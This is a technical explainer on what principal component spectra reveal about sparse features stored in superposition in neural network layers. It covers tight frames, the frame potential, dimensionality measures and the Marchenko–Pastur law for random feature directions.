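# What principal component spectra show when sparse features are stored in superposition

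## Features, superposition and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes how a set of data points spreads out. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, and measures the variance along each. These variances, listed in decreasing order, are the spectrum. Researchers apply PCA to the activations of artificial neural networks and to brain recordings, where each data point holds the activity of many neurons at one moment. They often treat the number of large variances as a rough count of the things those neurons represent.

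That count can be badly wrong if the neurons represent more things than there are neurons. Many interpretability researchers believe that trained networks do this, which they call superposition.

### Sparse features in overlapping directions

A feature is a variable that a layer of a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. Nobody has a definition that settles every case. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three and worked with a slightly circular one: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The model that they and most later authors use is linear. Each feature i has a value f_i, usually zero, and a direction w_i of unit length in the space of activations. The activations are the sum of the directions, each scaled by the value of its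 feature:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n = Wf

Here x is the vector of activations of d neurons, f is the vector of n feature values, and the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions.

A layer of d = 1,000 neurons might have n = 100,000 possible features, with about 100 active on any one input. The activity probability p is then 0.001, and the packing ratio n/d is 100. At most 1,000 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions, so the 100,000 feature directions must overlap. The overlap can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Even directions drawn at random overlap little. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, notes that their typical overlap shrinks like 1/√d. For 1,000 neurons that is about 0.03.

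Small overlaps still add up. To read feature i, a later layer can project the activations onto w_i, which gives

w_iᵀx = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_iᵀw_j) f_j

The sum on the right is the interference, and sparsity keeps it small enough for overlapping directions to be usable. If every active feature has the value 1 and the directions are random, 100 active features produce interference with a typical size of √(100/1,000), or about 0.32, against a signal of 1. If all 100,000 features were active, the interference would have a typical size of 10 and would hide the signal.

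With 100 active features, a readout that counts a feature as active whenever its projection exceeds one half would wrongly flag nearly 6% of the inactive features, about 5,700. With ten active features, the same rule would almost never make a mistake. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved a general version of this for features that are either on or off. If the directions are evenly spread and overlap little, a single linear map followed by a threshold finds exactly the active features, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is below the order of d/log n, which is about 87 in the example, up to an unspecified constant. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the whole activation vector can do better. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,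 give the sufficient width for k active features as the order of k log(n/k), which is about 690 neurons for k = 100, again up to a constant.

When features in superposition are not sparse, different mixtures of them can be represented by the same point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Dark red, with the mixture (1/3, 0, 0), then lands on the same point as salmon, with the mixture (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

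Networks can learn such arrangements during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The linear model is therefore an assumption about large networks, though a widely shared one.

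### From features to the activation covariance

The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when neither carries linear information about the other. The activation covariance C collects these numbers for all pairs of neurons in a d by d matrix. With μ for the mean activation vector and E for an average over inputs,

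C = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ]

The variance of the activations along a unit vector u is uᵀCu, where C is their covariance matrix. An eigenvector of C is a vector that C scales without turning, so Cu = λu, where λ is the eigenvalue. If u is a unit eigenvector, uᵀCu = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along u. A d by d covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. These are the directions of the principal components, and their eigenvalues in decreasing order form the spectrum.

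Putting the model x = Wf into this definition takes two lines:

x − μ = W(f − E[f])

C = E[W(f − E[f])(f − E[f])ᵀWᵀ] = W Σ_f Wᵀ

The first line holds because W is the same for every input. In the second, Σ_f is the feature covariance, the n by n matrix of covariances between features. If the features are uncorrelated, Σ_f has the feature variances v_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the product simplifies to

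C = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + v_n w_n w_nᵀ

Each feature contributes variance along its own direction, and these contributions add up in one d by d covariance matrix. In the running example, each feature takes the value 1 with probability 0.001, so its variance is about 0.001. The total variance is 100, so the average eigenvalue is 0.1, a hundred times the variance of a single feature. A principal component in such a layer mixes contributions from many features.

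C is a d by d matrix, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many features contribute to it. PCA on the example layer therefore returns at most 1,000 components, whether the layer holds 100,000 features or ten million, and PCA on the colour plane returns two components for three colours. The rank of W Σ_f Wᵀ also cannot exceed the number of features n, so a spectrum with r nonzero eigenvalues requires at least r features, provided that nothing else, such as noise, adds variance.

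None of this depends on whether a later layer can recover the features. Shi and colleagues define superposition to require that some decoder can recover them, but C depends only on the feature directions and the feature covariance. The same formula for C applies even when the features are too crowded for any decoder to recover.

### Why the mean comes off first

The subtraction of μ in the definition of C is easy to overlook. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) describes the two usual ways to compute PCA. One builds the covariance matrix from N samples and finds its eigenvectors. The other factorises the data matrix directly with the singular value decomposition, which avoids computing the covariance matrix. The squared singular values divided by N − 1 are the eigenvalues of C, but only if the user has subtracted the mean from the data. Standard covariance routines do this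 automatically, but the singular value decomposition does not.

Without centring, PCA uses the matrix E[xxᵀ] = C + μμᵀ. The extra term adds variance along the direction of the mean, equal to the squared length of μ. Features that are never negative have positive means, so μ = W E[f] is rarely zero. Its length depends on how much the feature directions cancel. In the example layer, the random directions cancel well, and the squared length of μ is about 0.1, enough to roughly double one eigenvalue.

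This changes if the feature directions all lean slightly toward one shared direction. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.1 with it. The 100 active features then push the activations about 10 units along the shared direction on average, and the uncentred matrix has an eigenvalue of about 101, compared with a typical 0.1. About 100 of that 101 comes from the mean, and only 1 is variance.

Kim and You proved that when the mean vector is long enough relative to the spread of the eigenvalues, the first singular vector of uncentred data lies close to the mean direction. The mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum of the text embeddings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a reassessment of claims that language models all give similar answers, so the paper's dimensionality measures use centred embeddings.

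Conventions for the feature covariance also differ. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a study of how correlated features are arranged, defines it as E[ffᵀ] without subtracting the mean, so its formulas need adjusting before they apply to the centred C.

### Three measures of linear dimensionality

Authors seldom report all d eigenvalues. They summarize the spectrum with one number, usually one of three, and the three can disagree. For example, the spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 has a total variance of 16, so its five components account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of the variance.

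The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k²

For the example, PR is 256/86, or about 3.0. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call PR a soft count. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR. The paper also cites earlier work in which the first PR principal components typically covered 70–80% of the variance.

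The entropy-based effective rank starts from the shares q_k = λ_k/Σλ and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k log q_k)

The entropy in the example is 1.30, which gives an effective rank of about 3.7. The appendix to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that PR never exceeds the effective rank and that the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) places both in one family, the Hill numbers that ecologists use to count effective species. Order 0 counts every nonzero share, order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, and order 2 is the participation ratio. Higher orders give less weight to small shares.

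The third measure is the number of components needed to reach a set share of the variance, here 90%. Three components of the example cover 87.5% and four cover 93.75%, so it takes four. The number depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 3 at 80% and 5 at 95%. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in a review of dimensionality in neuroscience, give 80% as a common choice. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) starts from 90% or 95% and adds a threshold that rises with the number of text classes, on the expectation that a fixed one would break down. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the participation ratio to avoid an arbitrary cut-off.

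The measures part company when a spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues | Nonzero eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal values | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 and a hundred of 0.01 | 105 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 5 |

The hundred tiny eigenvalues carry about 6% of the variance but raise PR by about an eighth and the effective rank by about half. Published effective ranks also depend on whether the entropy is computed from eigenvalues or singular values. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a study of language-model activations, uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 has an effective rank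 of 4.6 instead of 3.7.

Centring affects all three. In the example layer with the common tilt, the participation ratio of the activations is about 900 with centring and about 4 without it, although the layer holds the same 100,000 features in both cases.

### Few features or many

All three numbers describe what Jazayeri and Ostojic call the embedding dimension, the number of straight-line directions that the activity fills. Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish this from the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables behind the activity. A single variable, an angle, describes points on a ring, but a flat ring fills two dimensions and a twisted one fills more. The spectrum therefore overestimates the number of variables for a ring, but underestimates it under superposition, where 100,000 variables fill at most 1,000 dimensions.

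In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) asked whether activation vectors are made of fewer or more features than the dimension d. They classed PCA among the methods that make most sense if there are fewer. If a layer had fewer features than neurons, a large set of its activation vectors would all lie in a small subspace, which would be surprising, and PCA is the natural tool for finding that subspace. For the case of more features, they turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations as sparse combinations of many directions.

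They left the question open and proposed experiments to settle it. One was to freeze a trained network except for the weights into and out of a single layer, reset and retrain those weights, and check whether PCA-like methods find the same features both times. If PCA-like methods do and sparse methods do not, that would support the few-feature account. Another was to repeat the test with a wider layer in the second round of training.

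Those experiments need access to the network. A reader of a published paper, or a neuroscientist comparing recordings, may have only the spectrum. If it has r nonzero eigenvalues, there are at least r features, and there may be more, as in the example of three colours in a plane. In most layers all d eigenvalues are above zero, so this bound implies only that n is at least d. Any further information about n would have to come from the shape of the spectrum, which depends on how the feature directions are arranged, how unequal the feature variances are and which features tend to be active together.

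## Equal features arranged evenly give a flat spectrum

The spectrum is easiest to work out when the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance v. The variance then comes out of the sum for C as a common factor:

C = v(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w_n w_nᵀ) = v WWᵀ

The d by d matrix WWᵀ is the frame operator. It depends only on the feature directions, and its eigenvalues multiplied by v are the eigenvalues of C. If the directions have unit length, each one adds 1 to the sum of the diagonal entries of WWᵀ, so the eigenvalues of WWᵀ add up to n. The arrangement of the directions determines only how this total is divided among the d principal components.

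The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on [0, 1]. An active feature has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. Over all inputs the mean is p/2 and the mean square p/3, so

v = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.031. The subtracted term comes from centring and has little effect when features are sparse, lowering the value by 7.5% at p = 0.1 and by under 1% at p = 0.01.

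### Three or five features in a plane

Put three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, like the red, green and blue of the colour example:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 and 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The off-diagonal entry is 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. So C is 1.5v times the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues are 1.5v.

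Two perpendicular features with variance 1.5v each give the same matrix. If p = 0.1 for the three features, 1.5v is about 0.046. Two perpendicular features whose active values follow the same uniform distribution have that variance if each is active on about 15.7% of inputs. With unlimited samples, PCA would return identical spectra for the two data sets.

PCA would not find the feature directions either. The variance along any unit vector in the plane is 1.5v, so any two perpendicular axes are equally valid principal components. The axes that software returns for a finite sample depend on which inputs happened to be drawn.

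The pentagon also gives a flat spectrum. Its directions lie at angles θ of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 and the cosines of the five doubled angles sum to zero, the first diagonal entry is 5/2. The second is also 5/2 and the off-diagonal entry is zero, so both eigenvalues are 2.5v. For any regular polygon with n corners, both eigenvalues are nv/2.

Shapes like these appeared in the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues. If the shapes are regular and the dense features are always active, the two equal eigenvalues are 0.083 for the two dense features, 0.113 for the four stored at 80% sparsity and 0.077 for the five at 90%. The participation ratio is 2 in every case, but the eigenvalues rise and then fall because v shrinks as the features become rarer.

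### Tight frames

A tight frame is a set of directions whose frame operator is a multiple of the identity. For n unit directions the multiple has to be n/d, because d equal eigenvalues must add up to n. Every tight frame of unit directions therefore gives

C = (nv/d) I

with d eigenvalues of nv/d. The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal d, and it takes 90% of the components to reach 90% of the variance. If the features of the example layer formed a tight frame, every eigenvalue would equal the average of 100v.

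Such arrangements exist whenever n is at least d. One recipe starts from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. Keep any d of its n rows and divide by √d. The columns are then n unit directions, and the rows are still perpendicular, each with squared length n/d, so WWᵀ = (n/d) I. Keeping three suitable rows of the 4 by 4 matrix gives

(1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3

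These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and all three eigenvalues are 4v/3. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, used this method to build weights for a toy autoencoder by hand. In their example, with 256 features in 40 dimensions, every eigenvalue of the frame operator is 6.4. Hadamard matrices do not exist for every n, but Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, note that suitable rows of a Fourier matrix work for any n ≥ d.

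Differently shaped frames can have the same flat spectrum. The eight corners of a cube form a tight frame in three dimensions, with eigenvalues of 8v/3. Turning one face of the cube by 45 degrees produces a square antiprism but leaves the frame operator unchanged. The exception is n = d + 1. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Superposition* that a tight frame must then be a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

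Tight frames also minimize a quantity that measures overlap, the frame potential:

FP = Σ_i Σ_j (w_iᵀw_j)²

This sum of squared overlaps (FP), including each direction with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of WWᵀ. Since the eigenvalues add up to n, FP reaches its minimum, n²/d, when they are all equal. The participation ratio of the spectrum is n²/FP, so reducing the total squared overlap flattens the spectrum.

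The frame potential also determines the average interference. The interference on a readout of feature i has variance v Σ_{j≠i} (w_iᵀw_j)². The average of this variance over all features is v(FP/n − 1), which is at least v(n/d − 1). Cowsik and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for autoencoders whose encoder and decoder have separate weights. A network reaches the bound only if the product of the two weight matrices is symmetric and has d equal nonzero eigenvalues.

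Benedetto and Fickus introduced the frame potential in 2003. They pictured the directions as points on a sphere that push each other apart, much as electric charges do. Finding the best arrangement of charges on a sphere is hard because there seem to be exponentially many arrangements that are not the best but that no small movement improves. Benedetto and Fickus proved that the frame potential has no such arrangements, and that if n ≥ d, every local minimum is a tight frame. Mixon and colleagues showed that following the gradient downhill leads to a tight frame from almost every starting arrangement.

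### From low interference to tight frames in trained models

Networks minimize a prediction or reconstruction error, which is not the same thing as the frame potential. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a model in which the two are closely linked. Their network has quadratic activations and has to predict a weighted sum of squared features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

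(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_iᵀw_j)²

Here a_i is the importance of feature i, and k is the mean fourth power of a feature, which grows as features become sparser. The second sum is the frame potential without each direction's overlap with itself.

If k is below 3, the best solution stores the d most important features at right angles and drops the rest. If k is above 3, features of equal importance all share the space, each with the same length. For features that are uniform and symmetric around zero when active, k is 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. With equal importance, the spectrum is flat whether k is above or below 3, because d features at right angles also give d equal eigenvalues.

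The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues has no formula as simple as this, because it passes its output through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They studied it with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets, which they called the feature's dimensionality and Scherlis and colleagues call its capacity. Ivanov and colleagues use the name fractional dimensionality:

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_iᵀw_j)²

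The directions can have any length here. A feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, each corner of a triangle has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon has D_i = 2/5. In the trained models, the values clustered at fractions like these, and their sum was about the number of dimensions when the packing looked efficient.

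The sum cannot exceed the rank of W, and the proof shows what happens when it gets there. Split each direction w_i into its parts in the eigenspaces of WWᵀ, and let s_ik be the share of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ_k. The denominator of D_i equals w_iᵀWWᵀw_i, so

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_k s_ik λ_k

The reciprocal of an average is never larger than the average of the reciprocals, which gives

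D_i ≤ ‖w_i‖² Σ_k s_ik / λ_k

The squared lengths that fall in eigenspace k total λ_k times its dimension. Dividing by λ_k leaves the dimension, so summing the right-hand side over all features gives the total dimension of the eigenspaces, which is the rank of W.

The two sides of the bound are equal only if every feature direction lies entirely inside one eigenspace. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups, and features in different groups do not interfere. Within a group's subspace, the frame operator multiplies every vector by the same number, which makes the group a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that all matrices that reach the bound have this block structure. Ivanov and colleagues later proved it again using the spectrum and tested it on trained models.

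Scherlis and colleagues also gave a reason to expect networks to reach the bound. If giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity. It divides that capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for every partly stored feature. The argument assumes that any division is geometrically possible, and training may not find the best solution.

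### The sweep and its exceptions

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of these autoencoders, each with 1,024 equally important features. They used 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. In every run, the D_i added up to approximately the number of dimensions.

A sum close to the limit is stronger evidence for a tight frame at larger widths. Random feature directions would reach a sum of about nd/(n + d − 1). At 512 dimensions that is 342, or 67% of the limit, so a trained model that reaches 512 has organised its directions. At 16 dimensions random directions already reach 15.8, so a sum close to 16 is only weak evidence.

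A sum near the limit does not guarantee a flat spectrum either. Ivanov and colleagues showed that if a direction is spread over eigenvalues within 20% of some middle value, its D_i is at most 4% below its ceiling. A model's sum could therefore be within 4% of the limit even if its largest eigenvalue were 1.5 times its smallest.

The clearest departures came at high sparsity, where the sum fell slightly below the number of dimensions even though W still had full rank, and more features were spread over several eigenspaces. A small shortfall limits how common such features can be. If the sum is 2% short, features that fall at least 20% below their own ceilings can account for at most 10% of the dimensions.

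Some of this may come from stopping training too early. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the toy experiments with 20 dimensions. With 20 features, each could have had its own dimension, but after 1,500 training steps at a sparsity of 0.99, 82% of them appeared to share dimensions. The effect disappeared when training ran for 8,000 steps. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. Ivanov and colleagues do not test this explanation for their own runs.

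Bal's most crowded model, with 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, showed no pairs or polygons. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others, which Bal called diffuse sharing. Bal reports a D_i of about 0.08 for each feature, but the formula omits a factor of ‖w_i‖², which averaged 1.40. Including it gives about 0.11 per feature and a sum of about 18 out of 20. Random directions would also give about 18, so this measure gives no evidence that training spread the directions more evenly than chance.

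The performance of larger models gives some evidence that their spectra are flat. Cowsik and colleagues found that trained autoencoders had essentially the same loss as hand-built ones with perfectly flat spectra, over a wide range of packing ratios. This evidence is strongest when the packing is loose. At two features per dimension, random directions produce about twice the interference variance of a tight frame, so a network that used them should have a visibly higher loss. At 100 features per dimension, the difference in variance is only about 1%.

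### A step in the spectrum

A model can reach the bound without a flat spectrum, because the groups may have different eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a horizontal plane, and heads and tails point up and down along the vertical axis. The triangle contributes 1.5 to each horizontal direction of the frame operator and the pair contributes 2 to the vertical one, so the spectrum is 2v, 1.5v, 1.5v.

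Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement in their trained models. Where five features shared three dimensions, three had a D_i of 2/3 and two had 1/2. All five could instead have had 3/5, since five unit directions can form a tight frame in three dimensions, with eigenvalues of 5v/3 each.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Eigenvalues (in units of v) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
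| Perpendicular pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 |
| Three opposite pairs | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Tight frame of five | 5 | 3 | 3/5 | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 3 |
| Triangle and opposite pair | 5 | 3 | 2/3 and 1/2 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.94 |
| Pentagon and opposite pair | 7 | 3 | 2/5 and 1/2 | 2.5, 2.5, 2 | 2.97 |

The triangle with an opposite pair has a frame potential of 4 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 8.5, slightly above the minimum of 25/3, or about 8.33. It is not a local minimum, because tilting both vectors of the pair slightly toward the same direction in the triangle's plane lowers the frame potential.

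The toy models probably keep the arrangement anyway because of the ReLU. The frame potential squares every overlap, which removes its sign, but the ReLU treats positive and negative overlaps differently. When heads is active, the readout for tails is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error unless both are active. The overlaps within the triangle are negative too. Tilting the pair would give it a positive overlap with at least one corner of the triangle, which would cause errors. Elhage and colleagues suggest that toy models may learn perpendicular groups because these keep many features from interfering at once.

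The step in the spectrum measures local packing. In units of v, the eigenvalue of 2 means two features per dimension along the vertical axis, and 1.5 means three features in the two dimensions of the plane. This holds only if every feature has the same variance and every direction has the same length. In general, the eigenvalue of a group is the sum of v_i‖w_i‖² over its members, divided by the number of dimensions the group fills. If heads and tails had a squared length of 0.75 instead of 1, their eigenvalue would drop to 1.5v and the step would disappear. Three perpendicular features with variances 2v, 1.5v and 1.5v would produce the same step without any superposition.

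Trained models do not keep feature lengths equal. Elhage and colleagues found that the corners of their pentagons moved off the unit circle because the network had learned a negative bias to cut off noise and changed the lengths to compensate. In Bal's models, the mean squared length was 1.40 in the most crowded case and 1 where every feature had its own dimension. That 40% difference is larger than the 33% step between a triangle and an opposite pair. Scherlis and colleagues showed that a network can stretch or shrink any group without changing any D_i, so a network that reaches the bound can still have length differences of any size.

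Someone who has only the spectrum also doesn't know v, so they can learn only a ratio of 4 to 3 from the eigenvalues 2v, 1.5v and 1.5v. Groups with four and three features per dimension give the same ratio.

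## Equal features in random directions: the Marchenko–Pastur law

A tight frame requires the n feature directions to be arranged precisely relative to one another. The natural comparison is a layer in which each direction is random and independent of the others. The features are still uncorrelated and have the same variance v, so C = v WWᵀ as before, and only the frame operator WWᵀ changes.

### Almost perpendicular, a hundred thousand times

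Let u be a fixed unit vector and w a unit vector in a random direction. We can choose coordinates so that u is the first axis, which makes the overlap uᵀw the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1, and w is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. In 1,000 dimensions the average squared overlap is 0.001, which gives the typical overlap of about 0.03 mentioned earlier. The two vectors are then usually within about two degrees of a right angle.

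*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that the squared overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution, with mean 1/d and variance 2(d − 1)/(d²(d + 2)), or about 2/d². In 1,000 dimensions, only about 0.16% of pairs overlap by more than 0.1 in either direction. The largest overlap among 100,000 directions, which form five billion pairs, is about 0.2, and among a million directions it is only about 0.22. The largest squared overlap among n directions grows in proportion to (log n)/d, which is why the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues point out that this exponential growth is consistent with an average error that falls only as 1/d.

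With random directions, each feature's squared overlaps with the other 99,999 features add up to about 100, compared with 99 in a tight frame. The total overlap is almost the same in both arrangements, but random directions spread it less evenly across the d dimensions.

On average, random directions are perfectly even. Each one contributes (1/d) I to the frame operator in expectation, so

E[WWᵀ] = (n/d) I

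*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks learn common and rare features, treats random superposition as perfectly uniform by replacing WWᵀ with this average, which is also the WWᵀ of a tight frame. But a network has a single draw of W, and its WWᵀ generally differs from the average over many draws.

In a single draw with n = 100,000, the diagonal entries of WWᵀ are all close to 100 and the off-diagonal entries have a typical size of √n/d, about 0.3. Each off-diagonal entry is negligible, but there are nearly a million of them, and the first principal component is the direction in which they reinforce one another most. Along a unit vector v chosen in advance, vᵀWWᵀv is 100, plus or minus about 0.45. Along the first principal component, whose 1,000 coordinates are fitted to the draw, it is about 121.

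### The law and its edges

Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the full histogram of such eigenvalues in 1967. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard statement of the law and uses it to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a network. The law applies to a rectangular matrix whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, which excludes very heavy tails. As both sides of the matrix grow without limit and their ratio approaches a constant, the histogram of eigenvalues converges, with probability 1, to a fixed curve that depends only on that constant and the variance of the entries.

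For the feature directions, the entries of W have variance 1/d, and d and n grow together with a fixed packing ratio n/d. Let x be an eigenvalue of C divided by the mean eigenvalue, nv/d. If n is at least d, the density of x is

ρ(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2π(d/n)x) for x between x₋ and x₊

x₋ = (1 − √(d/n))², x₊ = (1 + √(d/n))²

and zero elsewhere. The eigenvalues of C therefore fill a band between the edges

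(nv/d)(1 ± √(d/n))²

For the example layer, with 100,000 features and v = 0.001, the band runs from 0.081 to 0.121 around a mean of 0.1. If n is smaller than d, the same formula describes the n nonzero eigenvalues, and the other d − n are exactly zero.

The edges are easier to remember for the singular values of W, the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The singular values lie between √(n/d) − 1 and √(n/d) + 1, so adding features moves their band upward but leaves its width at 2. With 100 features per dimension, the singular values run from 9 to 11 and the eigenvalues from 81 to 121. As features are added, the eigenvalue band widens in proportion to √(n/d), but the mean eigenvalue grows in proportion to n/d, so the band narrows relative to the mean.

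Each row of W belongs to one neuron and lists how strongly each of the n features drives it. The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products of these rows, so the spectrum is flat if the d rows are mutually perpendicular and equally long. As n grows, each row averages over more features, so the rows become closer to equal in length and any two become closer to perpendicular. The typical cosine between two random rows is 1/√n, about 0.022 with 2,000 features and 0.001 with a million.

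The theorem assumes independent entries, but the entries of a random unit vector are slightly dependent because their squares must add up to 1. Independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d produce vectors whose lengths, in 1,000 dimensions, typically differ from 1 by about 2%, and the discrepancy vanishes as d grows. Setting each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d at random avoids the mismatch, because the entries are independent and every vector has exactly unit length. The resulting rows are only nearly perpendicular, unlike those of a Hadamard tight frame, which uses the same two values. That difference alone spreads the tight frame's single eigenvalue into a band.

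### The spectrum flattens as features are added

The table gives the spectrum for 1,000 dimensions and four numbers of features. The band is relative to the mean eigenvalue.

| Features n | Features per dimension | Band of eigenvalues | Largest ÷ smallest | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 34 | 667 | 779 | 664 |
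| 10,000 | 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3.7 | 909 | 951 | 828 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.5 | 990 | 995 | 882 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.1 | 999 | 999.5 | 895 |
| Any tight frame | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

All 2,000 features in the first row have the same variance, but the spectrum declines smoothly, and the first component has 34 times the variance of the last. The decline comes entirely from the features' random directions. This row is the easiest to misread, because such a spectrum would usually be interpreted as a few important variables followed by many minor ones. The histogram is lopsided, with a peak at about a sixth of the mean and a long tail up to almost three times the mean. As n grows, it becomes narrower and more symmetrical, and approaches a semicircle centred on the mean.

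Relative to the mean, the band is widest when n = d, with edges at 0 and 4. The participation ratio is then about 500, even though there is no superposition and every feature could have had its own dimension. A participation ratio well below d therefore does not show that a layer represents fewer than d features.

The participation ratio (PR) does not require the full law, because it equals n² divided by the frame potential, the sum of all squared overlaps. That sum has n terms equal to 1, one for each direction with itself, and n(n − 1) others that average 1/d. It is therefore about n + n(n − 1)/d, which gives

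PR ≈ n² / (n + n(n − 1)/d) = dn/(n + d − 1) ≈ dn/(n + d)

The Marchenko–Pastur density gives the same answer. When the mean eigenvalue is scaled to 1, the variance is d/n, so the participation ratio is d/(1 + d/n). This result barely depends on the draw. With 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two random sets of directions would typically have participation ratios within one unit of each other.

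Taking reciprocals gives 1/PR = 1/d + 1/n, which is symmetric in n and d and dominated by the smaller of the two. PR falls short of d by d²/(n + d), which is 333, 91, 10 and 1 in the table. When n is much larger than d, this shortfall is about d/n as a fraction of d, so each tenfold increase in n cuts it roughly tenfold. Solving for n would then require very precise eigenvalues, and sampling from finitely many inputs also spreads the estimated eigenvalues.

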